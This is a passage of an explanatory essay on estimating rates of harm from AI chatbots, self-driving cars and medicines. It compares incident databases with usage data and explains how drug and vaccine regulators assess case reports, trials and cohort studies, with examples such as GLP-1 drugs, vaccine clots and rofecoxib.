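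The FDA's database of medical-device reports, MAUDE, looks more suitable for disproportionality analysis. It names products, uses standard codes for problems, and covers many devices without AI that could serve as a background. But nobody seems to have done such an analysis of AI devices there either, and the reports on them are thin. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them (63%). This doesn't mean those products are unsafe, because nobody knows how often people used each device. Babic and colleagues also point out that the two manufacturers may just be unusually diligent about reporting.

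All 943 reports lacked the event's location, and 32% lacked its date. About 91% described malfunctions, which may not have hurt anyone. Two reports were classified as deaths, but in one the device was said to be unrelated, and in the other the family saw no sign that it was involved. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) counted more reports, over 1,460 for 2015 to 2024, with a similar share of malfunctions (92%).

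*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found MAUDE reports for only 52 of 903 AI devices. It used the reports to study which devices manufacturers later recalled, rather than disproportionality. A reasonable first disproportionality analysis would compare the AI glucose monitor with ordinary glucose monitors, because both can give a wrong reading.

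### A rough check on ChatGPT

Shares can also be compared across products. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of mental harm that a support group collected between August 2025 and February 2026. ChatGPT featured in 126 of them, or 68%. With so few reports, chance alone gives a range of about 61% to 75%.

ChatGPT's share of use is hard to find. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT received about 76% of visits to AI websites in June 2025 and 53% in May 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google Gemini Gains Share As ChatGPT Declines In Similarweb Data* reports 64.5% for January 2026. Fortune (2026) reports app shares of 25.2% for Gemini and 15.2% for Grok, which leaves at most about 60% for ChatGPT.

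| Measure of use | ChatGPT's share of use | Share of reports ÷ share of use |
|---|---|---|
| Website visits, June 2025 | 76% | 0.9 |
| Website visits, January 2026 | 64.5% | 1.1 |
| Apps, early 2026 | at most 60% | at least 1.1 |
| Website visits, May 2026 | 53% | 1.3 |

The May figure dates from after the reports were collected, so it mainly shows how quickly the comparison can go out of date. The other ratios are all close to 1, meaning that ChatGPT appears in about as many reports as expected from its popularity. Morrin and colleagues also suggest that its large share of reports may reflect its market share.

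Even the small excess in the app figures could come from how the reports were collected. The form for relatives and friends had a tick-box for ChatGPT but none for Gemini, so people reporting on Gemini had to choose "other" and type the name. ChatGPT's share was 79% in reports from relatives and friends and 58% in reports from users themselves.

A ratio near 1 doesn't show that ChatGPT is safe, because the comparison is only with other chatbots. ChatGPT's share of the reports would match its share of the users whether every chatbot harmed one user in 1,000 or one in a million. A ratio of 1 would also be consistent with ChatGPT being about twice as risky as other chatbots, if its users were half as likely to report a harm. And "ChatGPT" covers many model versions, so one harmful version could have little effect on the overall ratio.

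Website visits are a poor measure of exposure. Someone who asks for a recipe and someone who talks to a chatbot all night each add one visit. Visit counts also exclude people who use a model through another company's product, as Search Engine Journal notes.

### Checking news against mandatory reports

Self-driving cars are a rare case where news-based data can be compared with a fuller record. California requires companies testing these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports with incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) from January 2019 to February 2025. They describe the period as 85 months, but the dates span 74.

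The AIID recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation only to 0.199, so delays in news coverage don't explain the mismatch.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases by how high the count was and whether it was rising. The phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.062. In the news data, 54% of months fell under "no evidenced occurrence", although the state received at least one collision report every month. The news data also missed three of the five dates when the level of collisions shifted.

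The test is somewhat harsh, because journalists don't try to cover every minor collision, and even a random sample of a few incidents a month would follow the full record only loosely. But trends in charts of AI incidents have the same problem, usually with harms that are much less visible than a car crash. A rise or fall over a few months in a news-based database is therefore very weak evidence of a change in the underlying harm.

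Mileage can also change the interpretation of incident counts. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the news stayed roughly flat while the cars drove more. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in driving, not greater danger per mile, explains the incidents. That may be right, but the fall in incidents per mile could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

Abraham and colleagues don't think a better formula would solve this. They propose panels of experts who would combine incident data with knowledge of the industry. Health agencies did something similar during COVID-19, when they declared which phase an epidemic was in despite incomplete case counts. Abraham and colleagues argue that people want such declarations and will find them elsewhere if experts don't make them. For example, an AIID blog post called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days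 later *The Guardian* reported this as the finding of a study.

To show what a panel could do, the paper examines the AIID's reports on self-driving cars, leaving out Tesla's because human drivers supervised those cars. It identifies three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival by 2022, and the accident that led to Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. This account makes more sense of the record than the software's analysis did. But no panel met, and the turning points were chosen after the state's data had been seen. The paper also assumes that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so risk mostly follows mileage. A panel asked whether the cars were getting more dangerous couldn't start from that assumption. Panels are a reasonable idea, but someone should first test whether two of them, working separately and without the state's data, reach the same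 answer.

### Estimating a trend for chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues instead estimate use and harm separately and compare their growth. They begin with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. In their main example, they ask how many of the conversations each year in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm include a response that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. The "harm" here is a bad response, which may or may not have led to an injury. In the terms used for grading single cases, the estimate covers the chatbot's behaviour but does not establish the harm link.

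The analyst then looks for the best available evidence, in four tiers:

1. A direct count from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports.
2. An estimate pieced together from several partial sources.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. No estimate, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

There is no direct count of these conversations, so the estimate is in the second tier. It starts with ChatGPT's weekly users, uses OpenAI's share of web traffic to scale up to all chatbots, and assumes that 18% of the total are American. It then applies two figures reported by OpenAI to every chatbot: the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, about 0.15%, and how often OpenAI's models responded badly in tests.

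| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly US chatbot users | 34 million in January | 243 million in December |
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Assumed share of bad responses | 60% | 60% to July, 20% in August and September, 8% from October |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Bad responses as a share of conversations | 60% | 33% |

The total rose by about two thirds while the share nearly halved. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning use is growing and harm per use is falling. If both were growing, the trend would be "escalating". The other two classes, "concentrating" and "receding", apply when use is shrinking.

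The yearly total of bad responses rose from 2024 to 2025, but on the same assumptions the monthly total would have reached roughly 600,000 in July 2025 and dropped to about 130,000 by December, close to the level of January 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect changes within a period.

The method uses incident databases to set a minimum for the amount of harm. A language model reads each entry, decides whether it matches the question, and estimates how many harms it describes. This raised the AIID's count for 2025 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that count came from two composite entries, one based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other on a survey of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

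The OECD's monitor had the opposite problem, with many entries for few events. Removing composite stories and duplicates reduced its 77 matches for 2025 to three individual cases, in which four people were harmed, and its eight matches for 2024 to one.

If we include only individual cases, the AIID's count rose from two to six and the OECD monitor's from one to three. The estimated number of conversations also tripled, which would suggest an unchanged rate, but numbers this small are compatible with almost any trend. Under the procedure, analysts should not infer a trend from a database with fewer than three matches in either year, and the AIID had only two for 2024.

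To test how certain their result is, Mengesha and colleagues assume that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction and each estimate of use by a factor of 1.5. They draw many random values within those margins and classify each draw. Of these draws, 58.6% are "mitigating", 31.6% are "unclassifiable" and 9.8% are "escalating".

These figures are not ordinary probabilities. With the same inputs, about 82% of the random draws come out as "mitigating" and 14% as "escalating". The method then moves some of this weight to "unclassifiable" because harm per use rose in some draws and fell in others. This is cautious, but the margins of error are rough guesses.

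The margins also don't properly cover the biggest assumption, that one company's figures apply to all chatbots. OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so the assumption came to matter more. If other chatbots handled 35% of the conversations in 2025 and still responded badly 60% of the time, the overall share of bad responses would have fallen to about 42%, not 33%. Using that figure in the same calculation lowers "mitigating" to about 33% and raises "unclassifiable" to about 55%, making "unclassifiable" the most likely class.

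OpenAI tested its own models on conversations it had selected as "challenging", so 60% is probably too high for ordinary conversations about self-harm. It published no results for models before GPT-4o and gave some results only as graphs or relative changes. Companion apps such as Character.AI may also differ from ChatGPT because they are popular with teenagers and designed to agree with the user. I trust the direction of the trend for ChatGPT more than any of the totals.

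The method is much more decisive with better data. Compulsory federal reports list 537 self-driving car crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.5, and the method gives 91% for "mitigating". Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify the trend for cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, and deepfake investment scams because they had too little data.

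### What developers would have to publish

The self-driving figures are better because companies must report crashes and someone counts the miles driven. Chatbot developers could supply similar data. The list below illustrates what they could provide, based on the gaps in the estimates above.

| Data | What it would make possible |
|---|---|
| Monthly users and hours of use for each model version, by country | Comparing rates of reported harm before and after an update |
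| Numbers of minors and very heavy users | Comparing products among the people most at risk |
| Use through other companies' products | Including use that website visits miss |
| Share of conversations about suicide or other crises, and share of bad responses | Replacing OpenAI's figures with each company's own |
| For AI agents, the number of tasks run with internet access or permission to spend money | Calculating incidents per task, like crashes per mile |

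Companies would need to keep their definitions the same from year to year, or explain any changes, because a new definition of a "bad response" could make safety appear to improve. Outside auditors should also be able to check a sample, since each company would be assessing its own product.

A regulator could collect exact usage figures and publish only ranges, since developers may object that detailed figures are commercially sensitive. Companies already have much of this information. For example, Anthropic found four break-ins in its scan of about 481 million transcripts, or roughly one in 120 million, a rate that nobody outside the company could have calculated.

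## How drug regulators combine case reports with trials and other studies

A high reporting ratio doesn't show that a drug causes a reaction, and neither do a few cases graded "probable". Cutroneo and colleagues write that disproportionality rarely supports a regulatory decision by itself. Someone has to read the flagged reports and compare them with any available trials, medical records and laboratory work. Regulators call this signal management, and they have rules on who does each part and by when.

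### The European procedure

In 2025 the European system produced 14,555 computer-generated summaries of the reports in EudraVigilance, covering 2,799 active substances. EMA's staff screen the reports on medicines that the EU approved centrally. National regulators share the work for medicines that countries approved themselves, usually with one lead country for each substance.

Whoever finds a possible signal has to validate it by checking whether the evidence justifies further work. Under EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017), they consider whether the product information already lists the reaction and how many cases remain after removing duplicates. They also look for plausible timing, recovery after stopping the drug, a similar delay before the reaction across cases, and a possible mechanism. Assessors use most of these features to grade single cases,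 but here a consistent pattern across the group also counts as evidence.

The rapporteur (the committee member responsible for the medicine) or the lead country has 30 days to decide whether the EU's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) should discuss a validated signal. PRAC then sets the priority, appoints someone to lead the assessment and makes a recommendation. According to EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026), a company that must supply more data usually has two months to supply it, and PRAC then takes 60 days to assess it. If PRAC wants to change the product information of a centrally approved medicine, a second EMA committee must endorse the change.

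The table shows what happened to the signals of 2025, using figures from EMA.

| Stage | Signals |
|---|---|
| Potential signals that EMA examined in detail | 1,201 |
| – closed without validation | 894 |
| – kept under observation | 99 |
| – still under examination | 175 |
| – sent on to PRAC | 33 |
| Signals from national regulators sent on to PRAC | 27 |
| Total that PRAC assessed | 60 |
| – change to the product information | 26 |
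| – routine monitoring judged sufficient | 12 |
| – assessment still under way at the end of the year | 21 |
| – full review of the medicine | 1 |

About 68% of EMA's potential signals came from screening EudraVigilance, 27% from the scientific literature and 4% from other regulators. EMA closed three quarters of all potential signals without validating them. But of the 39 signals that PRAC had finished assessing, two thirds led to new wording for doctors and patients. Some of these changes were minor, such as a note that the cancer drug afatinib can make eyelashes grow. A signal linking the blood-cancer drug ibrutinib to coughing was still open at the end of the year.

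Drug companies supplied few signals directly. In February 2018, a pilot scheme began for companies to look for signals in EudraVigilance, and by December 2025 regulators had received 61 separate notifications from them. Regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. These counts understate what companies found, because the pilot covered only some substances and companies could also raise a signal in a periodic report or apply to change the product information. The EU ended the pilot in 2025 and dropped the requirement for separate notifications.

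### The American procedure

At the FDA's drug centre, any staff member can open a record for a new signal. The FDA's *Collaborative Identification, Evaluation, and Resolution of a Newly Identified Safety Signal (NISS)* (2020) allows about 45 days to decide whether the signal deserves a full evaluation. If it does, a team from the relevant disciplines has six months when the risk could affect public health or the drug's balance of benefit and harm, and 12 months otherwise. The team makes a recommendation, but one senior official, the "signatory authority", makes the decision. Staff who disagree can take the matter to management boards.

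The official classifies the signal as an identified risk, an indeterminate risk or a refuted risk. The FDA uses "refuted" when there is adequate evidence that a link is unlikely. EMA's guideline uses the same word when assessors can't establish a causal link "at that point in time". If a new drug had eight poorly documented reports of hearing loss and no studies of the question, the FDA would call the risk indeterminate, but the signal could count as refuted under EMA's definition. The FDA's wording is safer because readers who see "refuted" in EMA's sense could easily mistake a lack of evidence for reassurance.

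Newer drugs get more attention. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, FDA reviewers screen reports every week for products approved within the last three years. Congress once required a summary of each drug's reports 18 months after approval or after 10,000 people had used it, whichever came later. The FDA (2024) explains in its staff guidance that it studied these summaries and found that they largely duplicated its existing work. Many drugs for rare diseases never reached 10,000 users, so they never needed a summary. Congress later removed the requirement.

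### What a trial can rule out

A randomised trial is the best way to test whether a drug causes a common harm. Researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance. But the trials that companies run before approval are relatively small, according to an FDA presentation.

A simple calculation called the rule of three shows how much the numbers matter. Suppose 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none develops liver failure. If each patient's true risk is *p*, the chance that all 3,000 escape is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest risk that is still compatible with this result at the usual 95% level, we set that chance to 5%:

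(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

3,000 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 1 in 1,000.

In general, if no events occur among *n* people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. The same rule gives the 6% limit for 50 clean replays of an AI system. If a million people go on to take the drug, the absence of liver failure in the trial is compatible with as many as 1,000 cases among them. Even that figure assumes the later patients resemble those in the trial and take the drug for about as long.

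By the same rule, a trial would need 300,000 people on the drug to have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a reaction that affects one person in 100,000. No company runs trials of that size before approval, and even if one did, a single case might look like a coincidence.

When a harm also happens without the drug, a trial has to detect a difference in how often it occurs between two groups. A trial needs about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a drug doubles the risk of a heart attack from 1% to 2%. If the drug doubles a risk of one in 10,000, each group needs about 235,000. Trials are therefore good at detecting moderate increases in common illnesses, while individual reports work best for rare and striking events.

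### Studies of medical records

After a drug is approved, researchers can use the records of people who took it outside clinical trials. The FDA often begins with a rough ratio of reports to prescriptions, using commercial data to estimate the number of prescriptions. This ratio isn't a rate of harm, because many events go unreported.

A *cohort study* avoids that problem by following everyone who took the drug, whether or not anybody suspected a reaction. Researchers count the events in this group and in a comparison group. Since the illness being treated can also cause the event, the best comparison is usually with patients starting a different drug for the same illness. Researchers then adjust for differences such as age and other illnesses, but they can only adjust for what the records contain.

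A *self-controlled study* compares different periods in the same person's life. The statistician Paddy Farrington developed the best-known version in the 1990s to study vaccines. In an invented example, 60 people have a seizure during a year in which they were also vaccinated. If the vaccine has no effect, the 28 days after the injection should contain about 60 × 28 ÷ 365 = 4.6 of the seizures. Suppose they contain 15, leaving 45 for the other 337 days. The rate in the four weeks after vaccination is then

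(15 ÷ 28) ÷ (45 ÷ 337) = 4.0

times the rate in the rest of the year. Genes, sex and long-standing illness can't explain this, because each person is compared with themselves. Something that changes over time still could, such as a winter virus that circulated during the vaccination campaign. The method also suits sudden events after brief exposures much better than diseases that develop slowly, and it needs care if the event affects whether people get vaccinated later.

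Laboratory work can show how a drug might cause harm. The FDA's reviewers consider the drug's chemical structure, its effects on the body and the behaviour of similar drugs. A plausible mechanism makes a causal claim more believable, but scientists can usually think of one for almost any reaction. A test that finds the mechanism at work in the patients who fell ill is much stronger evidence.

| Source | What it can settle | Where it is weak |
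|---|---|---|
| Case reports | Rare, distinctive events that seldom happen without a drug | Common illnesses, and any rate of harm |
| Randomised trials | Moderate increases in common events | Rare or delayed harms, and patients the trial excluded |
| Cohort studies | Rates of fairly rare events in ordinary use | Differences between patients that the records don't show |
| Self-controlled studies | Sudden events soon after a brief exposure | Slow diseases, and risks that change over the same period |
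| Laboratory studies | How the harm happens, and sometimes whether it happened in a given patient | How often it happens |

### Suicidal thoughts and GLP-1 drugs

GLP-1 receptor agonists imitate a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and appetite. Doctors prescribe them for diabetes and weight loss under brand names such as Ozempic and Wegovy. In July 2023, EMA began reviewing them after the Icelandic regulator passed on reports of suicidal thoughts, according to The Pharmacist. The review eventually covered about 150 reports, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA finds no link between GLP-1 receptor agonists and suicidal behaviour*. Reuters counted 265 reports on these or similar medicines in the American database since 2010, according to KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels*.

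These reports could never have shown whether the drug caused suicidal thoughts. In US government surveys, about 5% of adults have serious thoughts of suicide in a given year. Among a million people taking any medicine, about 50,000 would therefore have such thoughts each year even if the drug had no effect. Obesity and diabetes also often occur with depression. A careful assessor would have graded most of the cases "possible" at best.

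PRAC asked the manufacturers for more data and considered two studies of electronic health records. It concluded in April 2024 that the evidence did not support a causal link and that the product information needed no change, according to EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 8-11 April 2024* (2024). In one of the studies, by William Wang and colleagues, overweight patients taking semaglutide, the active ingredient in Wegovy, were about a quarter as likely to have new suicidal thoughts as those taking other weight-loss drugs. The other drugs included bupropion, which is also an antidepressant, so some of the difference may reflect who received which drug, although the researchers matched patients on their recorded history. EMA's own study found no support for a causal link in people with diabetes.

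The American evidence is stronger. Individual trials had recorded too few cases to estimate the risk precisely, so the FDA (2026) pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials covering 107,910 patients. Patients taking GLP-1 drugs had no increased risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, or of anxiety, depression or psychosis. The agency also ran a cohort study using insurance records from 2015 to 2023. It compared about 1.16 million people starting a GLP-1 drug with 1.08 million starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, another kind of diabetes drug, and found no increase in intentional self-harm.

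The two analyses have different weaknesses. Insurance records show self-harm that led to medical care, but they miss most suicidal thoughts, which the original reports were about. Trial staff can ask about thoughts directly, but the main weight-loss trials of semaglutide excluded anyone who had ever attempted suicide. A risk confined to people with such a history might therefore not have shown up in the trials, though a large one should have shown up in the insurance records.

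On 13 January 2026 the FDA asked the manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts from Wegovy, Saxenda and Zepbound. The drugs had carried the warning since approval because of experience with older weight-loss drugs, not evidence about these three. British regulators have also agreed with EMA's conclusion. Regulators needed two and a half years and data on more than two million people to resolve a concern that began with a small number of reports.

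### Blood clots after COVID-19 vaccination

In the spring of 2021, regulators accepted within weeks a causal link between AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine and a rare reaction, although no trial had shown one. About 12,000 people had received the vaccine in the main trials before approval. By the rule of three, those trials could have missed any reaction rarer than about one in 4,000.

In March, several European countries reported blood clots in recently vaccinated people. EMA first found that clots overall were less common in the reports than in the general population. If the agency had stopped there, it would have missed the problem, because ordinary clots in the legs and lungs are common enough to hide a rare kind. Some patients had clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with a low count of platelets, the blood cells that form clots. This combination is odd because a lack of platelets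 normally causes bleeding.

EMA compared the number of brain clots with the number it would expect by coincidence:

expected cases = people vaccinated × usual yearly rate × length of the window in years.

To illustrate with round numbers, five million people with a usual rate of seven cases per million per year would have 5 × 7 × 14/365 = 1.3 cases in a 14-day window. EMA estimated 1.35 cases among people under 50 by 16 March, and it had received 12 reports. At the usual rate, chance would produce 12 or more cases less than once in ten million times. That rate was uncertain, but even if it had been three times as high, chance would produce that many only once in 1,000 times. Under-reporting would have made the true gap larger. The main alternative explanation was publicity, since doctors who had read the news were looking for such cases.

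Laboratory work made that explanation much less likely. Publicity can lead doctors to report more clots, but it can't cause the unusual antibodies that tests found in patients' blood. In April, Andreas Greinacher and colleagues described 11 patients from Germany and Austria in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Nine were women, their median age was 36, and they had fallen ill between 5 and 16 days after vaccination. Tests found antibodies against platelet factor 4, a protein that platelets release, and showed that the antibodies activated platelets in the test tube. Doctors already knew this process from a rare reaction to the blood thinner heparin, but none of these patients had received heparin before their symptoms began. A Norwegian team found high levels of such antibodies in five health workers, out of roughly 130,000 people vaccinated in Norway.

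PRAC concluded on 7 April that the product information should list the clots as a very rare side effect. A later cohort study from Denmark and Norway supported this conclusion. It found seven brain clots among about 280,000 vaccinated people, while the researchers expected 0.3.

American authorities responded even faster to a similar vaccine from Johnson & Johnson. On 13 April they recommended a pause after six cases among nearly seven million doses. They lifted the pause ten days later with a warning, and in May 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take a different one.

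### Heart attacks and rofecoxib

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999. It was meant to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs, and many of its users were older people with arthritis. Heart attacks are common in that group, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to suspect rofecoxib or report the case.

The first strong evidence came from VIGOR, a trial designed to study stomach bleeding. Published in 2000, it compared rofecoxib with the older painkiller naproxen in 8,076 patients. Twenty patients had heart attacks on rofecoxib and four on naproxen, counting three that the original article had left out. Merck argued that naproxen had protected people's hearts, much as aspirin does. Another explanation was that rofecoxib promoted clots by suppressing a substance that keeps blood vessels open. Both explanations were plausible, and the trial could not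 distinguish between them because it had no placebo group.

A later trial, APPROVe, compared rofecoxib with a placebo. It tested whether the drug could prevent growths in the bowel, and followed 2,586 people who took one or the other for up to three years. Those on rofecoxib had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 person-years, against 0.78 for those on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

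These rates show why single cases were so uninformative. By the formula that Lane and colleagues used for prior odds, the odds that the drug caused a given patient's event were

(1.50 − 0.78) ÷ 0.78 = 0.92,

or a probability of 48%. Even someone who knew the trial's result could do no better than toss a coin over an individual case, unless the patient's history offered more to go on. An assessor in 1999 didn't know the result. Nearly every report would have been "possible", and a stack of "possible" grades for a common illness looks much the same whether or not the drug doubles the risk. Yet the total harm was very large. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated in 2005 that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

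### When case reports are enough

The FDA's guidance for staff accepts that case reports generally can't give a definite answer about causation. But it says a well-documented case can strongly suggest or even establish a causal link if the event is very rare, if drugs are its usual cause, or if it came back when the patient took the drug again. The agency's example is efalizumab, a psoriasis drug that suppresses part of the immune system. By early 2009, three patients who had taken it for years had confirmed cases of a brain infection that almost never occurs in people with a working immune system. The manufacturer withdrew the drug that year without needing a trial to confirm the link.

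In 2006, Jeffrey Aronson and Manfred Hauben proposed stricter criteria in the *BMJ* for reports that are convincing by themselves. One is finding the drug, or a product of it, in the damaged tissue, as with a kidney stone made of the medicine. Another is an injury whose location or pattern only the drug could explain, such as a burn where a tablet stuck in the throat. The criteria also cover infections traced to a contaminated product and damage that a specific physical or chemical test can prove. In each case, evidence from the patient's body takes the place of a comparison group.

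Regulators have relied on case reports far more often than these criteria would suggest. Igho Onakpoya and colleagues (2016) studied 462 medicines that at least one country had withdrawn because of adverse reactions between 1953 and 2013. For 72% of them, the supporting evidence consisted of case reports. Jean Lester and colleagues studied a milder action, safety changes to drug labels. They found that spontaneous reports contributed to 52% of the changes the FDA made in 2010, compared with 16% for clinical trials.

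These figures show what evidence regulators used, but not whether their decisions were right. Some of the withdrawn drugs may have been harmless, and once a drug is off the market, few people have a reason to study it further. Countries also disagreed, since 39% of the 462 medicines were withdrawn in only one country. Still, the decisions were not necessarily rash, because many of the drugs had close substitutes, so patients lost little when one was withdrawn.

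### How WHO grades events after vaccination

Vaccines need a slightly different procedure for single cases. Most people receive them while healthy, and a country may vaccinate almost every infant, so some illnesses and deaths will follow an injection by coincidence. Once a vaccine has been given, doctors also can't stop it to see whether the patient recovers. WHO's *Causality assessment of an adverse event following immunization (AEFI)* (2019) is a manual for the national committees that judge such cases.

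After checking that a case is eligible, the committee works through a list of questions. It asks whether there is strong evidence for another cause. It then asks whether the vaccine, or the act of vaccination, is already known to cause such events, and if so whether this one began within the period of increased risk. Next comes any strong evidence against a causal link, followed by other factors that might affect the judgement. A flowchart turns the answers into one of these classes:

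| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Consistent with a causal link | A reaction to the vaccine itself, a defect in its quality, a mistake in giving it, or anxiety about the injection |
| Indeterminate | The timing fits but there isn't enough evidence that the vaccine causes such events, or the evidence conflicts |
| Inconsistent | Coincidence, because something else caused the event |
| Unclassifiable | The committee lacks necessary information |

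Evidence about whole populations therefore helps determine the grade of a single case. This is sensible if the aim is to explain what happened to one patient, and Lane and colleagues' prior odds also draw on such evidence.

The grades are misleading when used to decide whether the vaccine can cause the reaction at all. For example, if a healthy 40-year-old nurse had developed a clot in the brain and a low platelet count nine days after the AstraZeneca vaccine, her case would have been "indeterminate" in early March 2021, when nobody knew of a link. By late April, the same file would have been "consistent with a causal link". If officials in March had counted only "consistent" cases, they would have found none and might have taken that as evidence that the vaccine was safe. *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)'s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization* similarly objects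 that only reactions already acknowledged in population studies can count as reactions to the vaccine itself.

WHO's classes still allow new reactions to be found. A case with suggestive timing and no other explanation is classed as "indeterminate", not coincidental, and a cluster of such cases can prompt an investigation, but only if somebody regularly searches the class for patterns. Once a link is official, however, committees will call more cases "consistent", and treating those grades as fresh proof of the link would be double counting. A committee could avoid both missing new reactions and double counting by recording two grades, one based only on the patient's own evidence and one that adds what is known about the vaccine. Anyone looking for new reactions would use only the first grade.

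### From monitoring to withdrawal

Regulators have many options short of taking a drug off the market. The table gives the usual ones in rough order of severity, with examples from EMA's list for 2025 and the cases above.

| State of the evidence | Usual response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak to support a link | Continue routine monitoring | The blood thinner dabigatran and rupture of the spleen |
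| Unresolved, but potentially important | Ask the company for data, or require a new study | Valproate taken by fathers and developmental disorders in their children |
| A link is reasonably likely | Add the reaction to the product information, and write to doctors if they need to act on it | The antipsychotic clozapine and a new aspect of its known risk to white blood cells |
| A serious risk, acceptable only for some patients | Restrict who may have the product, or require safeguards such as blood tests | The Johnson & Johnson vaccine in 2022 |
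| The harm outweighs the benefit | Suspend or withdraw the product | Efalizumab |

Certainty isn't the only thing that determines the response. EMA's guideline tells assessors to consider how severe and reversible the reaction is, how many people take the drug, what would happen if they stopped and whether they have an alternative. In an invented example, a drug will kill 20 of its users over the next year if a suspected liver reaction is real. Withdrawing it would cost five lives, because the substitutes are worse. Withdrawal saves lives on average if the probability *p* that the reaction is real satisfies

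*p* × 20 > 5, or *p* > 25%.

A blood test that would catch half the cases and harm almost nobody would be worth recommending even if there were only a few per cent chance that the drug was causing them. Regulators can therefore reasonably warn about a risk that is probably not real. They can also reasonably keep a drug on sale when it has certainly killed people, if its benefits outweigh its harms.

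Label changes are the most common formal step. They made up just over half of PRAC's 453 recommendations in its first six years, according to the trade publisher Citeline. They are appealing partly because they cost little, but a leaflet that lists every suspected side effect makes the important warnings harder to find.

### Acting early or waiting for better evidence

People who favour early action can point to rofecoxib. Peter Jüni and colleagues combined the trial results in the order they became available. In the results available by the end of 2000, patients on rofecoxib already had 2.3 times the risk of a heart attack (95% interval 1.2 to 4.3). The team concluded that the drug should have been withdrawn several years earlier. In Onakpoya and colleagues' review, the median delay between the first report of a reaction and the first withdrawal was six years, and it had not consistently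 shortened over the decades.

False alarms also cause deaths and illness, and true warnings can too. In October 1995 Britain's drug-safety committee wrote to doctors that some newer contraceptive pills roughly doubled the risk of blood clots. The added risk was real but small, around one extra case a year for every 10,000 women. Many women abruptly stopped taking the pill. The following year there were about 13,600 more abortions in England and Wales, a rise of 9%, and many researchers attribute much of the increase to the warning. Pregnancy causes more clots than any of the pills did. Telling women the absolute risk, and advising them not to stop before they had another method, might have prevented much of the harm without delaying the warning.

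EMA's guideline allows protective measures before an assessment is complete. Companies must tell the authorities within three working days if they discover a problem that needs immediate attention, but under the guideline they should avoid overloading this channel with lesser concerns. A temporary restriction is often the best compromise, since regulators can lift it if the concern proves unfounded.

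Ixchiq, a vaccine against the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya, shows how such a restriction can work and how regulators can still disagree. In 2025 reports emerged of older people who needed hospital treatment after receiving it. EMA temporarily stopped its use in people over 65 while PRAC conducted a full review. In July the committee lifted the age limit but advised giving the vaccine only to people at significant risk of infection. The FDA suspended the American licence in August after calculating that the risks outweighed the benefits in most plausible circumstances. PRAC was still following up a signal for the vaccine in March 2026, according to its minutes (EMA, 2026). Someone living through an outbreak has much more to gain from the vaccine than a tourist on a short trip, so the same reports can justify different decisions in different places.

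## Combining AI incident reports with experiments

Worsened delusions probably have the widest range of evidence of any harm in AI incident databases: case reports, medical records, chat logs, simulations and randomised experiments. A delusion is a false belief that someone holds with complete conviction whatever the evidence against it, such as that the neighbours can hear their thoughts. The question is whether chatbots make delusions worse in some users.

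This is a question of general causation, but it has the same two links as a single case. Chatbots have to encourage delusional beliefs (the behaviour link), and the encouragement has to make those beliefs stronger or more harmful (the harm link). Anyone with access to a chatbot can test whether it encourages delusions. Testing whether encouragement makes people worse is much harder, because no ethics committee would let researchers give people with psychosis a flattering chatbot to see whether they get worse.

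### Case reports and medical records

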